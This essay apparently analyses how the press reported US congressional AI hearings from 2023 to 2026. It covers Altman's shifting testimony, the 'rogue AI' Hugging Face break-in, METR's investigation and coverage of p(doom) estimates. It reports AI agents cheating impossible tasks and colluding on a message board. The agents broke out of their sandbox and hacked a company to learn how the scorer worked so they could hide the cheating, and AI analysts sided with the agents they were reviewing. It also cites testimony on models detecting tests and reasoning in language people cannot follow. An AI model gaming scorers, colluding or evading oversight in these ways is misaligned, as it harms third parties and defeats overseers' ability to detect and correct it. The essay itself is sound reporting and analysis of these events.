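
In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) still wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe" and that its abilities would create new areas of risk. He then discussed American leadership, cheaper AI and a $500 billion plan for data centres, and proposed no licence or agency.

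Altman left out even the short passage on safety when he spoke. He said Cruz's opening remarks had inspired him to depart from his script, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. Cruz had asked the country to choose between entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". Altman told a story about learning to program in an attic in St Louis, called American innovation magic and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either."

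The most widely quoted answer came later, when Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race if America copied the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Su and Smith agreed with him, and Intrator objected to a patchwork of rules.

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) and GigaLaw's short digest, *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, both reported correctly that Altman was talking about government approval. GigaLaw's headline, however, applied "disastrous" to regulation in general. Both articles left out Cruz's term "heavy-handed" when describing Altman's answer. Tech Policy Press changed the meaning more seriously in the summary above its transcript, which said Altman rejected proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems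 before rolling them out". Altman had said nothing against companies testing their own products, which they can do without asking the government for permission.

The mistake then spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI safety, quoted the summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems. Further down, he paraphrased the hearing at length, including Cruz's question, but his readers saw the wrong version first.

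Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that there were "almost zero mentions of any catastrophic risks, zero of existential risks". One of the few allusions was a joke by Senator Tim Sheehy, who said that he had worried about "Terminator and Skynet coming after us" but slept better knowing that these executives were behind the wheel.

Most of the news coverage adopted the language of the race. The wire story in The Boston Globe, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, had competition with China in its full headline, and PBS carried the same text. Washington Technology's *US dominance in AI needs to occur at every component layer* (2025), written for companies that sell to the government, took up the executives' argument that America must lead in everything from chips to applications. Tech Brew and GigaLaw instead focused on Altman's reversal. GigaLaw recalled that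 a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation in 2023. Altman did say "number one", but he was counting off a list that Kennedy had asked for and may not have been ranking it.

### The witness changed, and so did the room

Altman's message changed. In 2023 he raised the idea of licences in his opening statement, before any senator had asked, and later called for tests that a model must pass before its release, which is a form of prior approval. His 2025 statement, which he wrote before he heard Cruz's question, didn't mention licences. The word "heavy-handed" left him room to say that he still favoured a lighter kind of licence, but he didn't say so.

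Two Democrats also asked Altman about regulation. Amy Klobuchar asked if he supported rules based on risk, and he said that made a lot of sense. Brian Schatz asked whether companies could be left to regulate themselves. Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He did not name an agency, a test or a threshold in either answer. He might have been more specific with the Democrats if he had only been humouring Cruz.

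Altman's reasoning in 2023 makes the change harder to explain. He had wanted licences because of AGI, though he could not yet say when it would arrive. In his 2025 statement, he was confident that it would arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his account, the danger that licences were supposed to address had come closer by the time he stopped asking for them. He might answer that two years of experience had taught him how badly governments regulate, or that falling behind China had become the greater danger. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

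Still, Altman raised both regulation and American competitiveness in both years. At the 2023 hearing he called American leadership "critical" and warned that a badly designed agency could slow the industry down until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Four senators also mentioned China that day. Neither the Post story nor the early Associated Press version reported any of this. In 2025 he told Sheehy that "of course there need to be some guardrails".

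The committees account for much of the difference in emphasis. Graham asked in 2023, "Do you agree, Mr. Altman, that these tools you're creating should be licensed?" Cruz asked in 2025 how harmful requiring government approval would be. Both were leading questions, and Altman gave each senator the answer he wanted. The other witnesses also made a difference. In 2023 Marcus forced Altman to talk about his worst fear, and without that, two of the year's best-known headlines might not have existed. In 2025 the other executives on the panel had little reason to challenge him.

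It isn't possible to tell exactly how much of the difference came from Altman and how much came from the committee. Cruz's committee invited Altman to a hearing about removing restraints, and he wrote his statement for that audience. The best test would have been for Blumenthal to question him again in the same month as Cruz's hearing.

The evidence that reporters changed their approach is much weaker. In both Fortune headlines, the most famous witness asks Congress for something to do with regulation. The wire stories also featured Altman most prominently both times. Journalists noticed the same mood as well. The New York Times described a "friendly audience" in 2023, and Goldman found lawmakers "largely friendly and deferential" in 2025, though Altman was now telling them nearly the opposite. Reporters seem to have applied much the same habits to different testimony. Those habits sharpened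 the contrast, because they led reporters to leave China out of the first story and make the second mostly about China.

### How well does indexing explain it?

At both hearings, reporters mostly kept to the range of views that officials expressed, as indexing predicts. In 2023, senators of both parties wanted to regulate AI but disagreed about how. Blumenthal was open to an agency but worried that it would lack scientists and money, while Hawley feared that companies would capture it and preferred to let people sue the companies. Zakrzewski and colleagues reported Hawley's warning but quoted no one who thought that AI needed no new rules.

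By 2025 both parties wanted the United States to win the AI race. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "I'm all for winning", and her side's press release was titled *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. She and Cruz disagreed about how to win. Cantwell wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, to set standards for AI, and she criticised Trump's tariffs for turning allies into enemies. Cruz thought that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. A reporter who covered both sides of this dispute fairly would still have written a story in the competition frame.

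Oremus brought up critics whom the subcommittee had not invited, and the reporters who wrote about Altman's reversal compared him with his own past instead of with other people at the hearing. That comparison takes little work, since it needs only an old transcript, and it gave readers a reason to doubt Altman even when senators of both parties were being kind to him.

Bennett's theory describes how reporters follow officials, but here the witness followed them too. Altman asked for what senators wanted, which was rules in 2023 and speed in 2025. Journalists in 2025 therefore had hardly any testimony about catastrophe to quote.

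### Do later hearings follow the same pattern?

In June 2025, a month after Altman's second appearance, the House committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. Although the hearing's title was about competition, witnesses and members discussed loss of control over AI. The choice of witnesses probably affects what is discussed more than the title does, because Clark and Beall were willing to raise a danger that the four executives who testified in May had mostly not discussed.

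The two frames can also support each other. Someone who fears losing control of AI can argue that a race leaves too little time for safety tests, or that a rival's runaway system would threaten everyone. People worried about China can accept both points and still want America to go faster. This makes the competition frame convenient for reporters, who can present a warning about loss of control as one more reason to worry about China. Their stories may then leave out the part of the warning that applies to American companies.

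Senate committees kept holding hearings on AI's usefulness and on competition in 2026. A hearing on 3 March was titled "Less Hype, More Help", and another in June was about the race with China. Neither was billed as the kind of hearing Blumenthal opened in 2023, though committees still examined harm, in sessions on chatbots in September 2025 and on deception in July 2026. Competition had become a standard subject for AI hearings. A witness who wants to talk about control at such a hearing has to raise it with little help from the title, then hope a senator asks a question about it that a reporter can quote.

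## How was testimony about rogue AI agents reported in 2026?

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI experts called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, a Republican congressman from Arizona, asked them whether the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The Associated Press story about the roundtable, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), appears on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office. Its headline continues "Angst and fears of 'destruction' followed".

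The word "destruction" came from Crane's question. Other members worried about federal staff putting sensitive data into chatbots, about fake pornography, and about military AI that might refuse to kill on moral grounds. Many were also uneasy about Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to pay for more safety research. The headline writer chose the most frightening word in the story, but the reporter had already emphasised the threat by writing in the first sentence that the discussion "took a turn toward the existential".

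Newsday ran the same text. Web addresses are usually based on headlines, and the one for Newsday's copy contains the words "safety concerns", "Congress", "fears" and "hearing". It mentions fears but not destruction, and it refers to an informal roundtable as a hearing. Newsday's editors added 2023 photographs of the OpenAI and ChatGPT logos, although the story mentions neither.

Both copies quote Spencer Overton, a law professor, as telling the lawmakers that AI companies' incentives "are really what they should be". He then said that voters were relying on Congress, not on companies, for protection, so he probably said that the incentives were not what they should be, and the reporter or an editor left out a word. An outlet that reprints a wire story is unlikely to notice such a mistake.

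### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and code. Reporters could now cite a dated incident with a victim, whereas Stuart Russell had no incident to offer senators when he warned them about loss of control in 2023.

News outlets at first disagreed about how to describe the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 22 July that the models had "accidentally hacked into" the company. A day later, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's systems "had gone rogue". "Accidentally" suggests that nobody meant it to happen, while "rogue"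 puts the blame on the AI. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objected to "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that was great for clickbait headlines but hid important issues. The word was still in use at the end of September, when it appeared in the title of a Senate hearing.

Politicians also talked about a single AI. Senator Maria Cantwell raised the incident at a telecommunications hearing on 30 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026). She said of OpenAI that "one of its advanced models broke out of the sandbox", meaning the closed environment in which the company was testing it.

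On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for immediate open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. In their letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) described "a model" that had escaped its test environment and attacked another company. They also cited the threat to jobs and three hacks by Anthropic's models that Anthropic had failed to notice for months. They wanted the executives to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify about the dangers.

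### What METR found

The account of the attack changed on 26 August, when *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described many agents acting together. For the investigation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack.

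The investigators also looked for a motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to pass without cheating. They soon worked out the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer, the automatic program that marked their work, would check how they had got them. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating, rather than by stealing answer keys.

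Wijk and colleagues acknowledged limits to these findings. They spent six days on the premises and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded earlier incidents and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators said they had noted any other removal important to their conclusions.

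METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its AI services for free. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions. The finding had therefore been through some negotiation before any journalist saw it.

### The finding reaches the news

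Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that "thousands" of agents had used the message board. The reporter may have confused the 1,200 agents on the board with the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The story also left out the 700 agents that joined the attack.

Axios explained the agents' motive much better. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that the agents were like students who steal an answer key, then look for surveillance footage of the theft so they can replace it. Axios also reported the investigation's main limits: the investigators had six days, looked at a narrow range of dates and depended on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the hack.

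The agents' motive matters because it affects the remedy. If the only problem were a gap in OpenAI's security, OpenAI could close it. Cotra called closing gaps a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives would look for new ones. In her view, developers have to train models that don't want to cheat. A reader who knows only that the agents escaped will probably ask for tighter security instead.

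Other specialist outlets were more exact about the numbers. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* gave all three figures (about 1,200 agents, 700 attackers and 70,000 messages and files) and explained what the investigation had not covered. Semafor ran a separate story on the reliance on AI analysts, reporting that they sometimes sided with the agents they were studying. One analyst played down the use of stolen credentials partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the message board where the agents were plotting. In a column titled *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Platformer asked whether people should listen to the AI industry's calls for a slowdown.

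Anyone who followed the technology press closely in early September could have learned nearly everything in METR's summary, but only by reading more than one article.

### A senator takes up the story

On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had been the senior member of his party at the July 2023 hearing and now chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted his letter to Sam Altman, in which he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and demanded details of this and other incidents of "AI models going rogue". He also told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

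The passages that Axios quoted from Hawley's letter contain none of METR's numbers and no motive. Hawley was responding to OpenAI's own report on the incident, so he had less reason to use METR's figures. But he could have connected the break-in to extinction by arguing that far more capable agents, behaving in the same way, could do far more damage and hide it better. Without that argument, the letter's readers have to work out for themselves how a cheating scandal relates to a forecast of human extinction.

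Reporters differed in how they connected the breach to warnings about existential risk. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, wrote that Hawley had used the warnings "to bolster his inquiry", making clear that Hawley drew the connection. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* opened with "hundreds of rogue OpenAI agents" and went straight to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Associated Press took a wider and calmer view, and the summary of its story on ABC's site, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), referred to growing concern in Washington about AI programs "eluding human control".

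That phrase is close to a definition of the loss-of-control frame. In 2023 reporters mostly used the frame to explain forecasts, and sometimes the wrong forecast, as when an editor put extinction in the headline of a story about bioweapons. In September 2026 reporters were using it to describe something that had happened.

### The hearing on 30 September

Hawley called his hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the official page for the hearing, has links to the witnesses' written testimony. Five people testified:

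- Chris Painter, the president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company

None of the witnesses spoke for an AI company. Hawley said at the hearing that he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) attributed this to Hawley without a reply from OpenAI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) included one. A spokesperson said that the company had received the invitation on Friday, five days before the hearing, and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress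 in recent weeks. The spokesperson did not say that Altman declined because of the short notice. Still, someone who reads only Liu will picture a chief executive avoiding questions, while Roll Call's account may also lead readers to suspect that Hawley didn't mind being able to point out Altman's absence.

Most of the coverage was about who should pay for the damage. Roll Call put liability in its headline, as did Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, a report for Broadband Breakfast, which covers the internet industry. LaCasse used "accountability" in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Only Liu's headline, for Tech Policy Press, was about the threat itself.

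The day before the hearing, Hawley had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design, and at the hearing he told his colleagues that AI agents were "a product" like any other. He had already called for a right to sue AI companies in July 2023, and the testimony gave him a new example to support it. Reporters followed his framing because he was the chair, as indexing predicts.

Hawley's title is in some tension with his argument. Calling an agent "rogue" makes it sound as though the agent is to blame, but Hawley wanted to hold its maker responsible. Moody's objection to the word applies here, because a company might be happy for the public to think of its product as a disobedient employee.

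Ohm gave Hawley's idea legal support. He told the senators that state and federal law already offered some ways to sue, but that criminal law often requires proof of intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote with people in mind. He wanted strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for serious harm even if nobody could prove that it had been careless. Liu quoted him as saying that Congress could not wait for a complete set of AI rules, "springing like a pain from the heads of Congress". Ohm almost certainly said "Athena", the goddess who sprang fully grown from the head of Zeus. The mistake is harmless, but it shows how a reporter working from audio on a deadline can garble testimony.

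Gaudette described a different danger, in which AI does what a criminal wants. He told of an attacker who used AI to try to get into the control systems of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The committee itself therefore combined loss of control with deliberate misuse under the title "Rogue AI", as reports of Dario Amodei's testimony had done three years earlier.

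### METR's numbers in the hearing room

Painter told the senators what METR had found. He wrote in the opening of his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". According to Liu, he testified that roughly 1,200 agents had joined the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, the same figures as in the report. He also told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter said the hack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal".

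That is a fair summary of the report. Wijk and colleagues hedged about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, but they stated without qualification that the attack grew out of larger projects to fool the scorer. Liu doesn't mention that the agents were apparently seeking information about the scorer when they broke in.

One figure did change. Liu has Painter saying that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, while the report gave the number as "tens of thousands". Painter may have had a better count by then or been rounding, or Liu may have misheard him. The 1,200 agents that joined the board were 12 per cent of the total if there were 10,000, and at most 6 per cent if there were 20,000 or more. Most agents never took part in either case, but few accounts of the incident gave readers a total they could use to judge how common this behaviour is.

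The table follows the finding from METR's report to the coverage of the hearing.

| Account | On the message board | In the attack | Motive | Limits of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | about 1,200 | about 700 | "seemed" to be understanding the scorer | explained in detail |
| Axios, 1 September | "thousands" | no figure | understanding and manipulating the scorer | explained briefly |
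| Hawley's letter, as Axios quoted it | no figure | no figure | none | none |
| Painter's testimony, as Liu reported it | about 1,200 | about 700 | cheating and hiding it | none |
| Kokotajlo, spoken statement | no figure | "about a thousand" | goals other than the assigned ones | one incident, six days |
| LaCasse | no figure | "approximately 1,000" | none | none |
| Krishnan, opening paragraphs | no figure | "hundreds" | none | none |

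Krishnan's "hundreds" is correct, and it was all that readers without a subscription could see. LaCasse's "approximately 1,000" is wrong by METR's count. Kokotajlo told the senators that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong", perhaps as a round number between 700 and 1,200, and LaCasse repeated his figure accurately while summarising his testimony. Painter had given the right figure at the same hearing, so the mistake came from relying on Kokotajlo's figure instead of Painter's.

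The numbers were reported fairly accurately. Apart from the vague "thousands", the worst errors were less than a factor of two. Reporters dropped the hedge on the motive almost at once, and several later accounts left out the motive itself. Liability is probably part of the reason. When a product injures someone, a court examines what the manufacturer did, not what the product was trying to achieve. Hawley spoke at the hearing about agents that might crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. His argument holds whether the agents were studying a scorer, stealing answers or malfunctioning at random, so neither he nor a reporter covering his bill needed the detail that Cotra thought most important.

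Hawley also became more cautious in his claims about extinction. According to LaCasse, he told the hearing that he was unsure whether AI would go that far, but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks. Less than three weeks earlier, he had included the 10 per cent estimate in his letter to Altman. The two positions are compatible, since a person can mention a risk without being convinced of it, but people who read only the September stories would have thought extinction was central to his case.

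### What reporters took from Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo published the text of his five-minute talk two days after the hearing, so it can be compared with the coverage. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) focused on the plan at OpenAI and Anthropic to automate AI research, so that AI systems would design their successors. He used the break-in mainly as an illustration. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of this automation by the end of 2028. He told the senators that if it happened, the companies would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing.

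He then gave reasons why misbehaviour would become harder to detect. AI systems can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Researchers can now read a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. And AI systems are getting so good at hacking that they might be able to hide the evidence of what they did.

Liu quoted Kokotajlo's phrase about putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", and explained that this would reduce human supervision. Kokotajlo's original had one more repetition and he then called the whole idea "a recipe for disaster", but Liu's shorter version is accurate. Liu also cited Hobbhahn, who thought that the leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Hobbhahn was describing a possibility, whereas Kokotajlo gave a probability of 50 per cent, though both forecasts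 were for about the same time.

LaCasse reported more of Kokotajlo's argument but left out a condition. Kokotajlo said in the talk that larger swarms would follow if companies automate their research, unlike Amodei, who had dropped the condition from his own forecast when he spoke in 2023. LaCasse wrote that companies are relying on code that AI has almost completely written, and that this "will eventually produce" the larger swarms.

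LaCasse also reported his two recommendations in weaker terms. He wanted the government to redirect computing power away from AI research, and suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might cut the share they use for it from about half to 10 per cent. LaCasse mentioned possible requirements "to devote fewer resources" to improving AI, a phrase that doesn't convey how much a cut of four-fifths would matter to either company.

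Kokotajlo's other recommendation was much more transparency. He told the senators that METR's six days at OpenAI were like being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death but forbidden to ask about all the other dinosaurs that had escaped. Neither Liu nor LaCasse used the comparison when they described his testimony, though it seems well suited to a headline. LaCasse gave details more useful to a privacy lawyer, listing what Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose, including logs of incidents and the amount of computing power they devote to safety.

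The comparison was also harsher than anything METR had written. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI for inviting them back twice after a two-day first visit, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR depends on companies for access, unlike Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI partly so that he could speak more freely. Quoting both would have given readers a better idea of how independent the investigation was than quoting either alone.

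### China again

The hearing turned to China, even though its main example was a cyberattack by American AI agents on a company based in the United States. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly told his colleagues that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt in American development, because "we're not going to see China pause".

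Roll Call presented this as a disagreement among Republicans, with Hawley on one side and President Trump and most of the party on the other. But Liu reported that a Democrat, Gary Peters of Michigan, shared the fear that slowing down would put America at a disadvantage. Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place".

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, challenged the assumption behind other senators' worries about competition with China. He asked why a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would "allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its own tightly controlled economy. He has a point, since a government that fears losing control of its people has good reason to fear losing control of its AI. But the senators who worried about competition were mostly worried about China's laboratories, which could advance quickly in private even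 if the government restricted what agents do in public.

Kokotajlo also responded to the competition argument by suggesting, according to LaCasse, that limits on American companies could slow China's most advanced AI as well. He did not mention China in his five-minute talk, so a reporter had to read the written testimony or follow the questions to find this. The suggestion would hardly have made sense in the competition frame that dominated Altman's 2025 hearing, because everyone there assumed that America could only lose by slowing down.

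Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that people could not fully follow, and that they had no reliable solution. No one could have predicted this exchange from the written testimony, and Liu could report it only because the hearing was public.

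### When there is no transcript

Two weeks before the hearing, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, broke the news for Axios a week in advance, using a letter that Sanders had sent to his colleagues. The phrase "extraordinary dangers" in the article's opening sentence was therefore Sanders's own description of AI.

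Stan (2026) based *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* on Curi's report, and usefully added that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. But Stan changed Curi's description of Cotra from "one of the independent researchers" who investigated the break-in to "the independent researcher" who did so, and left out Wijk and Greenblatt.

Both stories were previews, as is most coverage of private events. Reporters can learn in advance who is going to speak and why the host thinks it important, but afterwards they have to ask people who were in the room. A senator who supports a pause in AI development, as Sanders does, is likely to remember the gravest warning, while one who opposes it may remember a speaker's doubts. A careful reporter would ask both but couldn't look up what the speaker said, so nobody could catch errors such as a missing "if"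 or 700 agents reported as a thousand.

Evidence also becomes harder to separate from opinion. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, Cotra had called the attack a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get", and had labelled this a personal view that did not represent METR or the other investigators. By 1 September Axios was calling the attack "a warning shot" without attributing the phrase to anyone. Hobbhahn used the same expression at the hearing, where it was clearly his own judgement. If Cotra used it in the briefing, a senator could easily have mistaken it for one of METR's findings.

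Private briefings let senators ask basic questions without worrying that an opponent will post the clip, and a speaker with an hour can explain a motive properly. The April roundtable, which the Associated Press called quiet in its headline, was a compromise of sorts, since members spoke informally but a reporter could quote six people by name.

The companies also do much of their talking in private. In 2023 Altman had dinner with about 60 lawmakers the night before he testified. In 2026 he did not testify at Hawley's hearing, and his company cited its dozens of meetings with members of Congress as evidence that it was engaged. In August, 19 Democrats asked Speaker Johnson for open hearings with AI chief executives under oath. On 29 September he joined Trump for a closed-door meeting with AI executives. Reporters could quote the safety commitment the executives signed and Trump's description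 of it as "morally binding", but they had no transcript of what anyone said before the signing.

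## How do reports convey probabilities and disagreement among experts?

When Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman about a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, that figure had been in the news for two days. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, had posted on X, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned the same day and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

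The two phrases sound alike, but the next decade runs to 2036 and the current one ends around 2030. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, probably by mixing up the two posts. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten years in its full headline, but CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left them out.

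### What "10 per cent" means

People in the AI industry use p(doom) to mean the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It is a subjective probability, meaning it describes how strongly a person believes something. Someone who says 10 per cent should find the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

The odds of dying in a plane crash come from counting crashes and flights, but as Shendruk points out, there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. A forecast of extinction is also hard to check afterwards. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days is doing well if it rains on about ten of them. Extinction can happen only once, so if everyone is still alive in 2036, a person who said 10 per cent and a person who said 1 per cent can both claim to have been right.

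Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks people should stop trusting it. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, agrees in its *FAQ* that the forecasts are rough but argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology is already guessing how dangerous it is, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than an official's unstated one. On that view, a reporter has good reason to publish Hubinger's number, as long as readers can tell that it is his opinion and not a measurement.

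Readers need to know what outcome a probability refers to, over what period, and under what conditions, if any. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent within a decade would mean about 65 per cent within a century, and 10 per cent within a century would mean only about 1 per cent in the first decade. This is only a rough guide, because many forecasters expect the danger to peak when AI far surpasses people. Still, a reader who sees no date could easily misjudge the urgency by a factor of ten.

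The outcome being estimated varies just as much. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for Axios, said that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. The article also has a chart, from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent by 2030. That study of 272 experts gave more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a bad enough cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Because the article is about how AI could kill us all, many readers will have taken 21.5 per cent as the chance of human extinction.

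Chivers (2026) came closer in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, a story for Semafor. The line beneath the headline quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which could lead to extinction but could also leave people alive and powerless.

When journalists report an expert's probability, the easiest part to leave out is the condition attached to it. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, noted that Marcus Williams of OpenAI had reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To work out the overall risk, a reader needs to know how likely regulation is and how much it would help. If someone thinks regulation is as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10 per cent, the overall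 risk is half of 70 plus half of 10, or 40 per cent. Williams's figure is an argument for regulation, but leaving out the condition turns it into a prediction that humanity will probably be extinct by 2029.

### Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given one of the most widely quoted estimates of the chance that AI will take over. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave a "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" and called the estimate a "wild guess".

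Hinton has talked about the risk many times, and the accounts differ. ZME Science cited an earlier, lower estimate. Digital Watch, a site about technology policy, summarised a public interview in *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) and a conference talk in *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*. Senator Bernie Sanders then quoted Hinton at a panel on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026.

| Account | Chance | Outcome | Period |
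|---|---|---|---|
| ZME Science, on the earlier estimate | 10% | "AI apocalypse" | 30 years |
| Fortune | 10–20% | AI "will take over" | none |
| Digital Watch, interview | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| Digital Watch, conference | 10–20% | wiping out humanity | none |
| Sanders | 10–20% | "wipe us out" | none |

Hinton may have changed the wording himself from one occasion to the next, so the reporters may not be responsible for all the differences. But the line beneath the headline of Digital Watch's conference story gives the chance as 20 per cent, while the article gives it as 10 to 20 per cent, and Digital Watch's editors must have chosen that line.

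Sanders left out the "wild guess" as well as the time period. According to the automatic captions in FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, he asked the panel whether people like Hinton were exaggerating. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied that they were "sugar coating it". He thought the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%" if companies went ahead with completely unregulated AI. Tegmark appeared to be correcting Hinton's number, but he had added that condition and changed the outcome to the end of "civilization as we know it".

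David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Sanders that Hinton, whose stated estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, personally believed the risk was more like 50 per cent and had lowered it only because other experts disagreed. If so, both figures are honest. The higher one is Hinton's own assessment of the arguments, and the lower one is what he thinks it reasonable to believe given that other clever people have looked at the same arguments and worry less. An article that lists his lower figure beside his colleagues' estimates would then count some of their opinions twice.

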